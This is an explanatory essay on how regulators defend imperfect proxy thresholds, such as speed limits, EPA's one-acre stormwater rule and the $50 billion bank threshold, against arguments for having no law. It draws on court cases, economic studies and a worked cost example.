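# How regulators have defended imperfect proxy thresholds against calls for no law

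## What is a proxy threshold, and what do its opponents want instead?

A proxy threshold is a cutoff on an easily measured quantity that determines whether a rule applies. Lawmakers use the quantity as a stand-in for risk, which is usually much harder to measure. Banking laws use a bank's total assets, and environmental laws use a plant's annual tons of emissions. Some recent AI laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The people who write these laws generally know that a proxy is always an imperfect measure of risk, since a large bank may be sound while a small one is fragile.

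Critics attack proxy thresholds for being imprecise. Some want a better number, but no-law opponents argue that a threshold's flaws are a reason to have no rule at all. Regulators have faced that argument for decades, in fields from banking to export control, and their answers have had mixed success.

### A speed limit and its misfits

Speed limits are the most familiar proxy threshold. Legislators want to prevent dangerous driving, and they limit speed because police can measure it. After Congress repealed the federal limit in December 1995, Montana for a while had no numeric daytime limit for cars. It had only a "basic rule" that motorists drive no faster than was reasonable and proper for the traffic, the weather, their brakes and other conditions, as Deseret News explained in *Montana's Speed Law Too Vague, Court Says* (1998).

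In March 1996, a Montana highway patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving his nearly new Camaro at a steady 85 miles per hour on a dry, almost empty road. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court noted that the officer had offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. The state's Attorney General could not name one either. He told the judges that it would depend on the conditions and ultimately on the discretion of the officer, and the state had about 190 officers on the road. The court struck down the speed provision as too vague. According to Truck News' *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits*, the vote was 4–3, and the Attorney General then said he would ask the legislature for fixed numbers. A numeric daytime limit took effect in 1999. Support for one had grown after road deaths rose, as Deseret News reported in *Sky No Longer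 the Limit on Montanabahn*.

A numerical limit removes the vagueness but introduces two kinds of error. It can be overinclusive, meaning that it catches cases that are not dangerous. Stanko would have broken any limit below 85 mph, although the court saw no evidence that he had lost control or endangered anyone. A limit can also be underinclusive, meaning that it misses dangerous cases, such as a driver who stays just under it on ice with worn brakes.

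Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, argued that such misfits come with having rules at all. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, matches responsible driving only loosely. On his account, it is a rule because officials follow it even when it gives the wrong answer; an official who drops it in those cases is using a rule of thumb. If he is right, an example of misfit doesn't by itself show that a threshold is bad, because good thresholds produce misfits too. The relevant questions are how many misfits a threshold produces and how much harm they do.

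Montana's basic rule was what lawyers call a standard. A rule settles in advance what the law requires, while a standard leaves much of that to an official or a court after the event. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Kaplow argued that rules typically take more work to write, and standards take more work to interpret and apply. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), he concluded that rules suit conduct that happens often, because the state works out the number once and everyone who has to obey or enforce it saves effort each time. Standards do better where behaviour varies so much that any given situation seldom recurs. He also warned against assuming that case-by-case judgment is more accurate in practice, because courts don't spend unlimited effort on every case.

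### Cliffs and drift

Overinclusion and underinclusion would exist even if firms didn't react to the threshold, but they do. A large jump in duties at the threshold, called a cliff, gives firms a reason to stay just below it. French firms with 50 or more employees face substantially more regulation than smaller ones, and Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, observed that many firms have exactly 49. They estimated the burden at about one year of an average salary, paid once, plus a 0.04% payroll tax. They also estimated that removing it would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%, and by far less if firms can easily enter the market.

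Newer evidence from Finland suggests that some older estimates of the harm from sharp thresholds may be too low. Between 1973 and 2009, Finnish firms paid a payroll tax about 2.5 percentage points higher once their annual capital depreciation passed €50,500. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, estimate that the threshold reduced the number of firms above it by 18% and lowered the employment, capital and value added of the firms it affected by 10%. The shortfall extended to firms more than eight times the size of the threshold, because a firm that limits its growth one year starts the next from a smaller base. Conventional comparisons of firms above and below the threshold show almost no effect, because they count firms that limited their growth as unaffected by the policy.

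The Finnish threshold was for raising revenue, not preventing harm. A regulator setting a safety threshold would have to weigh the same losses against the harm prevented. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, modelled firms whose output harms outsiders and which escape regulation by staying small. A firm that shrinks to qualify for the exemption does more harm per unit but produces fewer units, so the net effect can be positive or negative. The exemption also shifts harmful activity towards exempt firms, which makes the underinclusion worse.

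Drift happens more slowly, as the link between the measured quantity and the risk weakens. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a threshold Congress adopted in 1970, when that was a substantial sum. *Regulatory Tripwires*, a white paper by Todd Zywicki for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US think tank, puts the equivalent today at more than $80,000, while a shorter ICLE piece, *The Trouble With Bright Lines in Financial Regulation*, puts it above $75,000. The threshold was meant for unusual sums but now catches fairly ordinary ones, and Zywicki argues that the many low-value reports can hide the suspicious transactions.

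### Three demands that sound alike

Complaints of this kind can support different conclusions. A critic may want to keep the rule but use a better measure, keep the measure but change the threshold, or have no rule.

Workplace safety provides an example of a measurement critic. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran a plan that targeted workplaces for inspection if their injury rate exceeded a cutoff. Li and Singleton (2017) used this cutoff in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* to study what inspections achieve. Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms that comply fully. It also misses dangerous firms whose rates look low because they report inaccurately or because their hazards have not yet caused grave harm. On this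 account, the cutoff is both overinclusive and underinclusive, which is a serious criticism. The proposed remedy was a richer database covering several dozen characteristics of each workplace, so that OSHA could identify the dangerous ones.

Zywicki's paper criticizes thresholds but, in his words, "does not argue against financial regulation". It calls thresholds arbitrary and describes their cliffs, their drift and the lobbying around them. An opponent of any law could agree with most of this, but Zywicki wants regular review of the thresholds that remain, indexation (automatic adjustment by a published measure such as inflation) and supervision based on risk. He also leaves open the repeal of existing thresholds that he thinks are flawed. Because one critic can hold different positions on different rules, it helps to ask which change each complaint would justify.

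### A worked example

Suppose 20 of 1,000 firms are dangerous, and the regulator cannot tell in advance which ones. Each dangerous firm will do 50 million of harm unless it is examined, and examining any firm costs 1 million. All costs below are in millions.

| Policy | Firms examined | Dangerous firms caught | Cost of examination | Harm missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
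| Examine everyone | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Threshold | 60 | 16 | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| Threshold no better than chance | 60 | 1.2 on average | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The threshold in the third row saves 740 compared with no law, even though it has the faults critics usually complain about. It misses a fifth of the dangerous firms, and 44 of the 60 firms it catches are harmless.

The last row shows why. Examining a firm is worthwhile when the chance that it is dangerous, multiplied by 50, exceeds the cost of 1, which means a chance above 2%. In the whole population the chance is exactly 2%, so examining firms at random, or examining all of them, gains nothing. Among the 60 firms above the threshold, the chance is about 27%. More generally, if a threshold catches *n* firms, *d* of them dangerous, and examination costs *c* per firm against a harm of *H*, the rule is better than no law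 only when *d/n* is greater than *c/H*. The proxy must improve on random selection by enough to cover the cost of the examinations and any other costs of the rule.

The same arithmetic gives a different total for each of the three demands. A better measure that caught 60 firms, 18 of them dangerous, would reduce the total from 260 to 160. Lowering the threshold to catch 200 firms, 19 of them dangerous, would reduce it only to 250. Having no law would raise it to 1,000.

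Selection beats chance by varying amounts, which have to be measured. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at some plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Using a model fitted to the experiment, they estimated that the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though its information on plant pollution was poor. That supports selecting firms over picking them at random, but officials used judgment to select them, so it also supports a standard over a fixed number.

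In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that randomly assigned inspections by the US regulator OSHA each led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years. Better targeting could have averted up to twice as many injuries. OSHA tends to favour workplaces with high past injury rates, but Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) observe in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that these may not be the places where an inspection helps most.

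### The case for no law

The example favours the regulator because it assumes that examination is cheap and never fails, and that no firm changes its behaviour to avoid it. If examining a firm cost 15 million, the good threshold would cost 1,100 million in total, and having no law would be better. The break-even point is a little over 13 million per firm, and losses from cliffs would lower it.

"No law" still leaves some protection in place. After the Stanko ruling, Montana's police could still charge drivers with reckless or careless driving. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, makes a similar point about workplaces. Compulsory insurance for injured workers reduces deaths by an estimated 22%, and product liability and criminal penalties add further incentives. Suppose that insurance and the courts already prevent a fifth of the harm in the worked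 example. No law then costs 800, and a threshold no better than chance costs 812. The good threshold costs 220, so the argument works only against weak proxies. It is also less convincing for small firms, which, as Kaplow notes, often cannot pay the damages a court awards.

Rules can also shield incumbents. Bradford points out in *Does Size Matter* that the fixed costs of compliance are less of a burden for larger firms. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, the economist distrusted regulators on this point, citing the US aviation board that restricted new airlines and the communications regulator that held back cable television. A threshold that exempts small firms seems to address this worry only in part, because a small firm that wants to challenge a large one must at some point cross the threshold.

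The harm from false assurance is harder to estimate. A firm below the threshold can seem to have been cleared when nobody has examined it. If customers and inspectors become less careful as a result, the rule may leave them worse off than if they knew the firm was unexamined. The dangerous firms with low injury rates suggest how this could happen, but they don't show how often it does.

A bad rule may also stay in place. Zywicki reports little political interest in revisiting the $10,000 cash threshold, despite wide agreement that it is out of date. Firms lobby to keep thresholds that benefit them. An opponent who wants no law can reasonably say that the fair comparison is between no rule and fifty years of this rule as it becomes outdated.

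Some evidence in this debate is about the duty a law imposes and has little to do with its proxy threshold. US law caps debit-card fees for banks with more than $10 billion in assets, on the theory that merchants would pass the savings on to customers. ICLE cites research in which about three quarters of merchants did not change their prices. If that finding is right, the cap failed at its purpose, and choosing the banks in a better way would not have fixed it. That is a real argument for repealing the cap, whatever threshold it uses.

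### The nirvana reply and its limits

Defenders of a flawed rule usually respond by asking what it is being compared with. Demsetz (1969) gave the classic statement of this argument in *Information and Efficiency*. In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), he criticised economists who compare an existing arrangement with an ideal one, find a discrepancy and "deduce that the real is inefficient". He called this the nirvana approach, and argued that the useful comparison is between real alternatives, all of them imperfect. In *Alligators in Nirvana*, a speech she gave as a commissioner of the US securities regulator, Peirce retells George Stigler's illustration, in which the judge of an opera contest hears a flawed first singer and gives the prize to the second without listening to her.

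Listing a threshold's errors shows only that it is imperfect, which nobody disputed. To justify their position, opponents who want no law also need to show that having no rule would do less harm.

Demsetz, however, was criticizing Kenneth Arrow's argument that markets underinvest in invention and that government or another non-profit body should therefore finance it. Demsetz replied that a flawed market does not prove that government would do better. His reasoning therefore applies to regulators too. Someone who points to 1,000 million of harm and concludes that there must be a threshold has not checked whether a threshold would do better than no law. Peirce herself used Demsetz's argument to support exempting some small companies from an audit requirement.

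The argument that an imperfect threshold is better than no law fails when a comparison shows that no law would be better, as it does at 15 million per examination. It also fails when the defender ignores the insurance and courts that would remain without the law. It has little force against a critic who wants a better measure, provided that the measure exists and the regulator can afford it, because that critic is already comparing real alternatives. For example, showing that a threshold costing 260 is better than no law does not answer a critic who can offer one costing 160.

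The comparison is also harder to carry out than to claim. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, accuses Demsetz of failing his own test. Two years before he named the nirvana approach, Demsetz had published a well-known account of private property that Cole considers a perfect example of it. A comparison that once favoured the rule can also stop favouring it, even if the statute stays the same. If drift reduced the dangerous firms among the 60 from 16 to one, the threshold would cost 1,010 million, slightly more than having no law.

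## What must a regulator show when a court is told the number is arbitrary?

A court reviewing a threshold decides whether the body that set the number had the power to set it and, in some cases, whether that body gave adequate reasons. Unlike the worked example, the court does not weigh the effects of the rule against the effects of having no law. In the United States, a legislature hardly has to explain its number, but an agency does, and a court can reject an agency's unexplained number even if the rule does more good than harm.

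### Lines drawn by a legislature

The best-known defence of legislative line-drawing is Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky taxed the recording of mortgages that ran for more than five years and exempted shorter ones. The Supreme Court struck down the tax because it saw no difference between the two kinds of loan that could justify taxing only one. Holmes argued that the law has to separate night from day and childhood from maturity, although each shades into the other. Any dividing point looks arbitrary by itself, because a point slightly to either side would do nearly as well, but the law needs one even though neither logic nor mathematics can fix it exactly. He concluded that judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

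Modern courts are at least as lenient as Holmes wanted. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court considered a federal law that required cable television operators to obtain local franchises but exempted some systems that served only buildings under common ownership or management. Two systems with the same equipment could therefore face different duties because of who owned the buildings. An appeals court found no rational basis for the distinction, and the Supreme Court reversed.

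Under *Beach*, a challenger has to rule out every conceivable justification for the line. It makes no difference whether Congress had that justification in mind, and "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data" is enough. The Court then suggested a justification of its own: common ownership might indicate a small system, where regulation would cost more than it was worth to subscribers. In other words, the Court defended ownership as a proxy. It also called the exact position of such a line "virtually unreviewable". (Courts are much stricter when a law classifies people by race, for example, or restricts a fundamental right.)

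### Lines drawn by an agency

Congress often leaves the number to an agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court said a rule is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. Judges look for a rational connection between the facts the agency found and the choice it made.

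This is stricter than the *Beach* test mainly because judges hold an agency to the reasons it gave when it made the rule, whereas they may think up a justification for Congress.

Two disputes over the same kind of threshold, eleven years apart, show what those reasons have to include. Rain washes soil, fertilizer and chemicals off building sites and into streams. In 1987, Congress amended the Clean Water Act to make the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) require permits for the most serious sources of polluted stormwater first. The categories included discharges "associated with industrial activity", storm sewers serving at least 250,000 people, and those serving 100,000 to 250,000. The parties later disputed how EPA counted those people, but nobody asked Congress to justify the figures.

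### Five acres without data

EPA thought construction was comparable to industry when it was intense enough, and it used the area of disturbed land to identify such sites. It first proposed to exempt most sites under one acre. After regulated businesses complained about the administrative burden, it raised the exemption to five acres for all sites. It added that larger sites use heavier equipment to remove vegetation and bedrock.

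The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged the change. It wanted permits for more sites, so it was not arguing for no law. In the Ninth Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1992), two of the three judges agreed that the five-acre line was arbitrary. EPA had cited no information showing that work on smaller sites was non-industrial. It also argued that the exempted sites were too trivial to matter, but it had no data to support this and had conceded that even small sites could significantly affect local water quality. The majority wrote, "Without data supporting the expanded exemption, we owe no deference to EPA's line-drawing."

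Judge O'Scannlain dissented. He admitted that EPA had said little to justify treating two-acre sites differently from five-acre ones. But he noted that EPA had considered measuring the duration of the work or the quantity of soil removed, and had given reasons for preferring area. He added that NRDC had offered no evidence that the exempted sites were industrial, and that "line-drawing is often difficult". The majority thought the agency should lose when the record lacked evidence, but O'Scannlain thought the challenger should.

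The same opinion upheld another of EPA's imperfect proxies. To decide which storm sewers served enough people, EPA had used 1980 census figures and the Census Bureau's definition of an urbanized area. The court said NRDC had solid arguments for preferring the 1990 census and another measure of density. But EPA had considered eight ways of defining these sewer systems, and it chose the 1980 census because its figures were the most widely available when EPA wrote the rule. The Ninth Circuit held that its role was to decide whether the choice was rational, which is a lower standard than being the best choice.

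NRDC's victory changed little in practice for a decade. After the court sent the exemption back, EPA announced in December 1992 that it did not think the ruling automatically brought small sites under the existing requirements. According to EPA, regulations covering sites of one to five acres took effect on March 10, 2003.

### One acre with a record

EPA set out the new rule in the Federal Register (1999). It covered sites that disturb at least one acre but less than five, and it relied on a different part of the statute, which directed EPA to regulate further sources of stormwater "to protect water quality". The threshold now had to be a sensible way of protecting water, rather than mark the point at which construction becomes industrial, which perhaps no acreage could do. The new legal basis also allowed EPA to exempt some sites above the threshold and cover some below it.

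The evidence was much fuller. EPA reviewed more than twenty studies of construction sediment, most of them on larger sites, and funded measurements at two small sites in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a 1.72-acre office development, solids in the runoff averaged more than 15,000 milligrams per litre during construction and about 200 afterwards. At a 0.34-acre house lot, they averaged 2,788 during construction and 132 afterwards. Two sites are a small sample, and the house lot was below EPA's one-acre threshold, so the measurements support regulating small sites in general better than they support that particular threshold.

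To justify setting the line at one acre, EPA relied on how much land each option would cover. Sites above five acres accounted for 78.1% of all the land that construction disturbed, and lowering the threshold from five acres to one brought in another 19.4%. Sites below one acre made up about a quarter of all sites but only 2.5% of the land, so including them would have added many permits for little benefit. EPA warned that this would overwhelm the officials who issue permits. Runoff from very small sites is also less likely to collect into a channel, and the law requires a permit only if it does.

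EPA then provided for the sites that the one-acre line would get wrong. Officials could waive the permit if a study of the local waters showed that controls were unnecessary, or if little erosive rain was likely during the work. The rain waiver had a threshold of its own, based on an index of how much soil the expected rainfall can wear away. EPA calculated how many of 134 locations around the country would qualify under three possible cutoffs:

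| Cutoff on the rainfall index | 15-day project | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 31% | 15% | 9% |
| 5 | 60% | 47% | 27% | 12% |
| 10 | 78% | 60% | 37% | 22% |

EPA first proposed a cutoff of 2 but settled on 5, on the grounds that sites below 5 would not reasonably be expected to harm water quality. The table shows the effect of each choice, but not why 5 is better than 4 or 6. Commenters had supplied no data for any other figure.

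Designation worked in the opposite direction, letting officials require a permit for a site of less than one acre if it contributed significantly to pollution or to a violation of a water quality standard. EPA also closed a loophole by counting the total area of a larger development, so a builder with five quarter-acre lots under one plan needed a permit.

### Why the second rule survived

Home builders and Texas cities challenged the one-acre threshold and lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Environmental Defense Center, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2003). The cities argued that the agency had no more data to support a threshold of one acre than one of five. The builders pointed out that most of the studies concerned larger sites. One of the two studies on small sites had concluded that nobody could generalize about their effects, and the other had measured sites without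 erosion controls, which the builders considered a worst case.

EPA replied that soil, slope and rainfall do not depend on the size of a site, so an acre of a small site can lose soil as fast as an acre of a large one. It added that small sites might lose more soil per acre, because their builders were less likely to have an effective plan for controlling erosion. The court accepted this extrapolation and held that EPA could act preventively even if nobody could quantify the link between small sites and damaged water. Agencies do not have to carry out the "perfect study", and judges will defer to an agency's decision not to fund one.

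The builders also argued that the waivers created an unfair rebuttable presumption, with no science behind it, that a site was harmful unless its builder proved otherwise. The court held that the waivers were only exemptions and that offering them was reasonable.

The designation power also helped EPA answer the opposite complaint, that its rule covered too few facilities. Environmental groups noted that EPA had left out about 100,000 facilities whose runoff resembled that of plants it already regulated. The judges were "troubled" that the original distinction had rested on industry codes instead of pollution. But they accepted EPA's explanation that it lacked the nationwide data to regulate the whole group, and that officials could designate harmful facilities locally.

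Comparing the two cases suggests that the court accepted weak evidence for the exact number once EPA had good evidence for regulating that kind of site. The 2003 opinion did not require EPA to prove that one acre was better than two, although, according to NRDC, the home builders' association had proposed a two-acre line during EPA's consultations. The comparison is imperfect because different judges heard the cases and the statutory basis had changed. In 1990 EPA was exempting sites from a permit requirement that Congress had imposed, whereas in 1999 it was extending permits under a broad instruction to protect water. Had EPA cited the twenty studies in the first case, they would have made the five-acre exemption harder to defend, because they suggest that sites below five acres do real damage.

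### A number without a link to risk

The cities also challenged EPA's use of population density to decide which small storm sewers needed permits. They relied on *Leather Industries of America v. EPA* (1994), in which another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, had rejected several of EPA's limits on metals in sewage sludge.

EPA had to protect people and the environment from pollutants in the treated sewage sludge that farmers spread on fields as fertilizer. For some metals, including chromium, it capped the concentration at the 99th percentile of what a national survey had found in sludge. A percentile measures only how unusual a concentration is, so the dirtiest 1% of sludge would exceed the cap even if all of it were safe. EPA had no adequate evidence that chromium above the cap posed a risk, so the court sent the limit back. EPA then dropped its chromium limits for sludge spread on land.

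That is unusual, because the challengers ended up with no limit. NRDC's victory in 1992 had eventually led to a stricter rule. The outcomes differed because of what EPA found when it looked at the evidence again.

The Ninth Circuit distinguished the sewer rule from the sludge caps. EPA had documented that denser development produces more polluted runoff, largely because roofs and roads stop rain from soaking into the ground. The statute did not require "pinpoint precision" about the population at which permits become necessary. A regulator can therefore defend a proxy that correlates only loosely with harm, but it will find it much harder to defend a convenient statistic with no demonstrated connection to harm.

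### When no level is safe

Opponents of air quality standards brought an ambitious legal challenge to a regulator's numbers. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set limits "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety, and to review them every five years. In 1997 EPA tightened its limits for ozone and fine particles. It believed neither had a known safe level, so any concentration above zero might harm someone.

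Industry groups argued that this left EPA no principled way to choose a limit. A limit of zero would shut down much of the economy, they said, and any higher limit would accept some harm. If the statute did not specify how much harm was too much, they argued, Congress had handed its lawmaking power to EPA. The Constitution forbids that unless Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency.

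The D.C. Circuit largely agreed in 1999. It thought EPA had considered sensible factors, such as the severity of the health effects and the number of people affected. But those factors showed only that lower limits are safer, which is true down to zero. EPA had set ozone at 0.08 parts per million, and the same reasoning could have supported 0.07 or 0.09. In the court's view, this left EPA free to choose any point between zero and a level just short of a lethal London smog. The judges gave EPA a chance to adopt a narrower reading of the statute that would limit its own discretion, rather than striking the statute down.

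In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. If Congress has given an agency too much power, the agency can't fix the problem by promising to use only part of it, because the limit has to be in the statute. The Court found that limit in the word "requisite", which it read as sufficient but no more than necessary. This was at least as definite as other instructions the Court had approved. It had previously upheld, for example, a law that let an agency set prices that were "generally fair and equitable". Congress does not have to supply a formula for how much harm is too much.

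The Court added that Congress must give an agency more guidance when it grants broader power. Congress must give substantial guidance on air standards that affect the whole economy, but it need not tell EPA how to define the small "country elevators" exempt from certain grain-storage rules. The ruling also left EPA's particular numbers open to challenge under the ordinary test for agency decisions, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them under that test in 2002.

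If the industry's argument had succeeded, it would have threatened limits on many hazards besides ozone. Many have no known safe level, so any limit above zero involves a judgment about acceptable risk. The home builders made a version of the argument against EPA's power to designate small sites, and the Ninth Circuit rejected it, citing *Whitman*.

### Can an arbitrary choice be rational?

In *Thin Rationality Review* (2016), the Harvard law professors Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argue that it can be rational for an agency to pick a number arbitrarily. The agency may have good reasons to regulate, and to do so now, but none to prefer one number to its neighbours. More research might settle the question, but it takes money and time, and the harm continues in the meantime. The agency should be able to explain to a court why it stopped looking, but it cannot give a reason for the exact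 figure when none exists.

An agency could use Gersen and Vermeule's argument to avoid looking for evidence at all. The argument is most persuasive when an agency is choosing within a range that the evidence leaves open, such as between one acre and two. It is less persuasive when nobody has tried to find out what the range is. EPA's position in 1992 is an example. EPA had not said that data on small sites were unobtainable or too expensive. It had raised the threshold fivefold because of complaints about burden and then assumed that the exempted sites did not matter.

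If courts are too strict about imperfect numbers, agencies may write fewer rules and use more discretion. *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling* (McGarity and Wagner, 2003) cites a history of the US car safety agency by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst. That history found that judges' demands for comprehensive justification helped push the agency away from writing general rules and towards recalling defective cars case by case.

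### What has changed since 2024

For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. But the Court left in place deferential review of agencies' factfinding and policymaking. If a statute gives an agency discretion to set a number, judges decide how far that discretion extends and then apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test to the number.

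The stormwater cases show which parts of a rule are more open to challenge after *Loper Bright*. The court upheld the one-acre line mainly on EPA's evidence and reasoning, a kind of review that *Loper Bright* leaves largely unchanged. It upheld the power to designate smaller sites partly by deferring to EPA's reading of the statute. *Loper Bright* did not overturn earlier rulings of that kind, but an agency claiming a similar power today would have to persuade the judges that Congress granted it. O'Scannlain's defence of the five-acre line would also be weaker today, because he treated the line as a reasonable interpretation of "industrial activity". And an agency still cannot replace a number that Congress wrote into a statute, as the Supreme Court held in the greenhouse gas case *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014).

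The Supreme Court has since ruled similarly. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), which concerned the environmental review of a railway, it told judges to respect agencies' choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness". In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it refused to require a numerical cap on the money a regulator could collect for telephone and internet subsidies. But the duty to explain remains demanding. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), a 5–4 majority suspended an EPA plan for cutting smog across 23 states because EPA had probably failed to explain whether its emission limits would still make sense if many of those states dropped out.

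### What goes into a record that survives

McGarity and Wagner reviewed thirty years of court challenges to the models EPA uses to predict environmental harm. A threshold is a very simple model, one measurement with an assumed connection to risk. They found that judges know models simplify reality, and that judges do not insist on perfect data if the agency explains itself. They also warned that a few unfavourable rulings are unavoidable. Their findings apply less well to agencies such as OSHA, whose statutes arguably demand stronger evidence.

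The explanation should cover the options the agency rejected as well as the one it chose. In the Federal Register, EPA reported that it had considered thresholds of half an acre, one acre, two acres and five acres. It also considered the intensity of the work, but found that too difficult to quantify. It found that waivers based on slope or distance from water would be unworkable across so many small sites. EPA also dropped a proposed waiver based on predicted soil loss, because most builders did not know how to do the calculation.

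EPA admitted that size "may not be the most ideal predictor" of which sites need regulation, but argued that protecting water depends as much on a rule people can apply as on the science behind it. The admission does not appear to have hurt EPA's case in court. But in 1992, EPA's concession that small sites could cause significant harm had helped defeat the exemption, because EPA had no evidence to counter it.

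Waivers and designation make a number easier to defend, but they postpone some disputes. The Ninth Circuit declined to decide whether officials might designate a site without adequate proof that it pollutes, and left that question for a builder who had received such a designation order.

Finally, the agency has to answer serious objections before the rule is final, since judges may disregard reasons that its lawyers supply later. EPA failed to do this when environmental groups asked it to regulate forest roads, which by its own account could produce up to 90% of the sediment from forestry. EPA argued mainly that the groups had raised the issue too late and in the wrong proceeding, and hardly addressed whether the roads needed regulating. The judges ordered EPA to reconsider the roads in the same opinion that upheld the one-acre line.

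## Why was the $50 billion bank threshold replaced?

EPA had to justify its acreage threshold in court because an agency had chosen it. Congress wrote the $50 billion bank threshold into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, so under *Beach* a bank had almost no chance of persuading a judge to reject it. Banks instead complained to Congress, which raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018. Five years later, a bank with about $209 billion in assets collapsed so quickly that the government stepped in to protect all its depositors.

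### What happened at $50 billion

Congress passed Dodd-Frank after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when the government rescued several large firms for fear that their failure would bring down others, a danger economists call systemic risk. The Act required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to hold large banks to stricter standards than small ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation*, a December 2017 report for Congress, sets out the main duties.

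The Fed ran a stress test on each bank, projecting its losses in an imagined recession to see whether it would stay solvent. The bank had to plan its capital accordingly, keep enough liquid assets to survive losing access to funding markets, and limit how much it could lose if any one counterparty defaulted. It also had to appoint a chief risk officer and write a "living will", a plan for winding itself down. Some duties started at a lower threshold, such as the requirement that a firm with more than $10 billion run its own stress test.

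The threshold applied only to bank holding companies, the parent firms that own most large US banks. The researchers found one bank above $50 billion that was exempt because it had no holding company. They also counted 43 nonbank financial firms of that size in 2016, such as insurers and brokers, which were exempt unless a council of regulators designated them. To prevent one kind of avoidance, Congress included the "Hotel California" provision, which kept a large firm that had taken bailout money under the rules even if it sold its bank.

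### Size as a stand-in for contagion

A bank's failure spreads when other firms depend on it or when nobody can untangle its business quickly. Many economists therefore think complexity and interdependence matter more than size. The Congressional Research Service accepted this and noted that size is imperfectly correlated with both. But size is much simpler and more transparent to measure, and the agency said a dollar threshold can be a cheap and workable proxy if the correlation is strong enough.

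Robert DeYoung, a finance professor at the University of Kansas, explained how bank size relates to risk at a July 2015 Senate Banking Committee hearing, published as *Measuring the Systemic Importance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (2016). He said larger banks tend to have more volatile earnings, less liquidity and more connections to other firms, and are harder to value when they fail. He then gave an example in which size did not predict risk. US Bancorp and PNC mostly made domestic loans and funded them with stable deposits. Bank of New York Mellon and State Street were broadly similar in size, but they made few loans, relied on less stable funding, and ran systems that securities markets need to operate. A scoring method from the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, which combined size with several other measures, rated the second pair as far more dangerous.

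A size threshold therefore misclassifies some banks, and the Congressional Research Service concluded that the data could not show whether $50 billion was the right one. Banks just above the threshold were only slightly larger than those just below it, and banks varied in so many other ways that no natural cutoff separated risky banks from safe ones. Even the score that regulators use to identify the most important global banks, which combines twelve indicators, has no obvious dividing point.

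The report lists banks above $50 billion as of June 2017, including the US arms of foreign banks. The list shows roughly which banks each possible threshold would cover.

| Assets | Banks | Combined assets | Share of total | Treatment under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $250 billion | 12 | $12,561 billion | 77% | Stricter standards apply automatically |
| $100–250 billion | 21 | $3,330 billion | 20% | Fed stress tests continue; the Fed may add other standards |
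| $50–100 billion | 5 | $368 billion | 2% | Free of the stricter standards, except for the risk committee |

These shares are close to the ones EPA used to justify regulating construction sites down to one acre. The same argument would put the bank threshold at $100 billion, if combined assets are a fair measure of the danger.

The list has wide gaps only near the top, such as the one between US Bancorp, at $464 billion, and Morgan Stanley, at $841 billion. A bill before the Senate in 2015 would have put the automatic threshold in that gap, at $500 billion. That threshold would have covered six banks but not Bank of New York Mellon or State Street, although the bill would have let regulators add smaller banks individually.

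### The attack in Congress

Richard Shelby, the Alabama Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, called the $50 billion threshold arbitrary. He said it imposed costs on regional banks that lent mainly to small businesses and local communities, and spread supervisors too thinly to watch the banks that mattered. He also argued that banks above the threshold had little reason to reduce their systemic risk, because behaving more cautiously would not move them below it. This is a real weakness of a size threshold, since a bank can become safer by holding better assets or simplifying its business but still has to shrink to get below the line.

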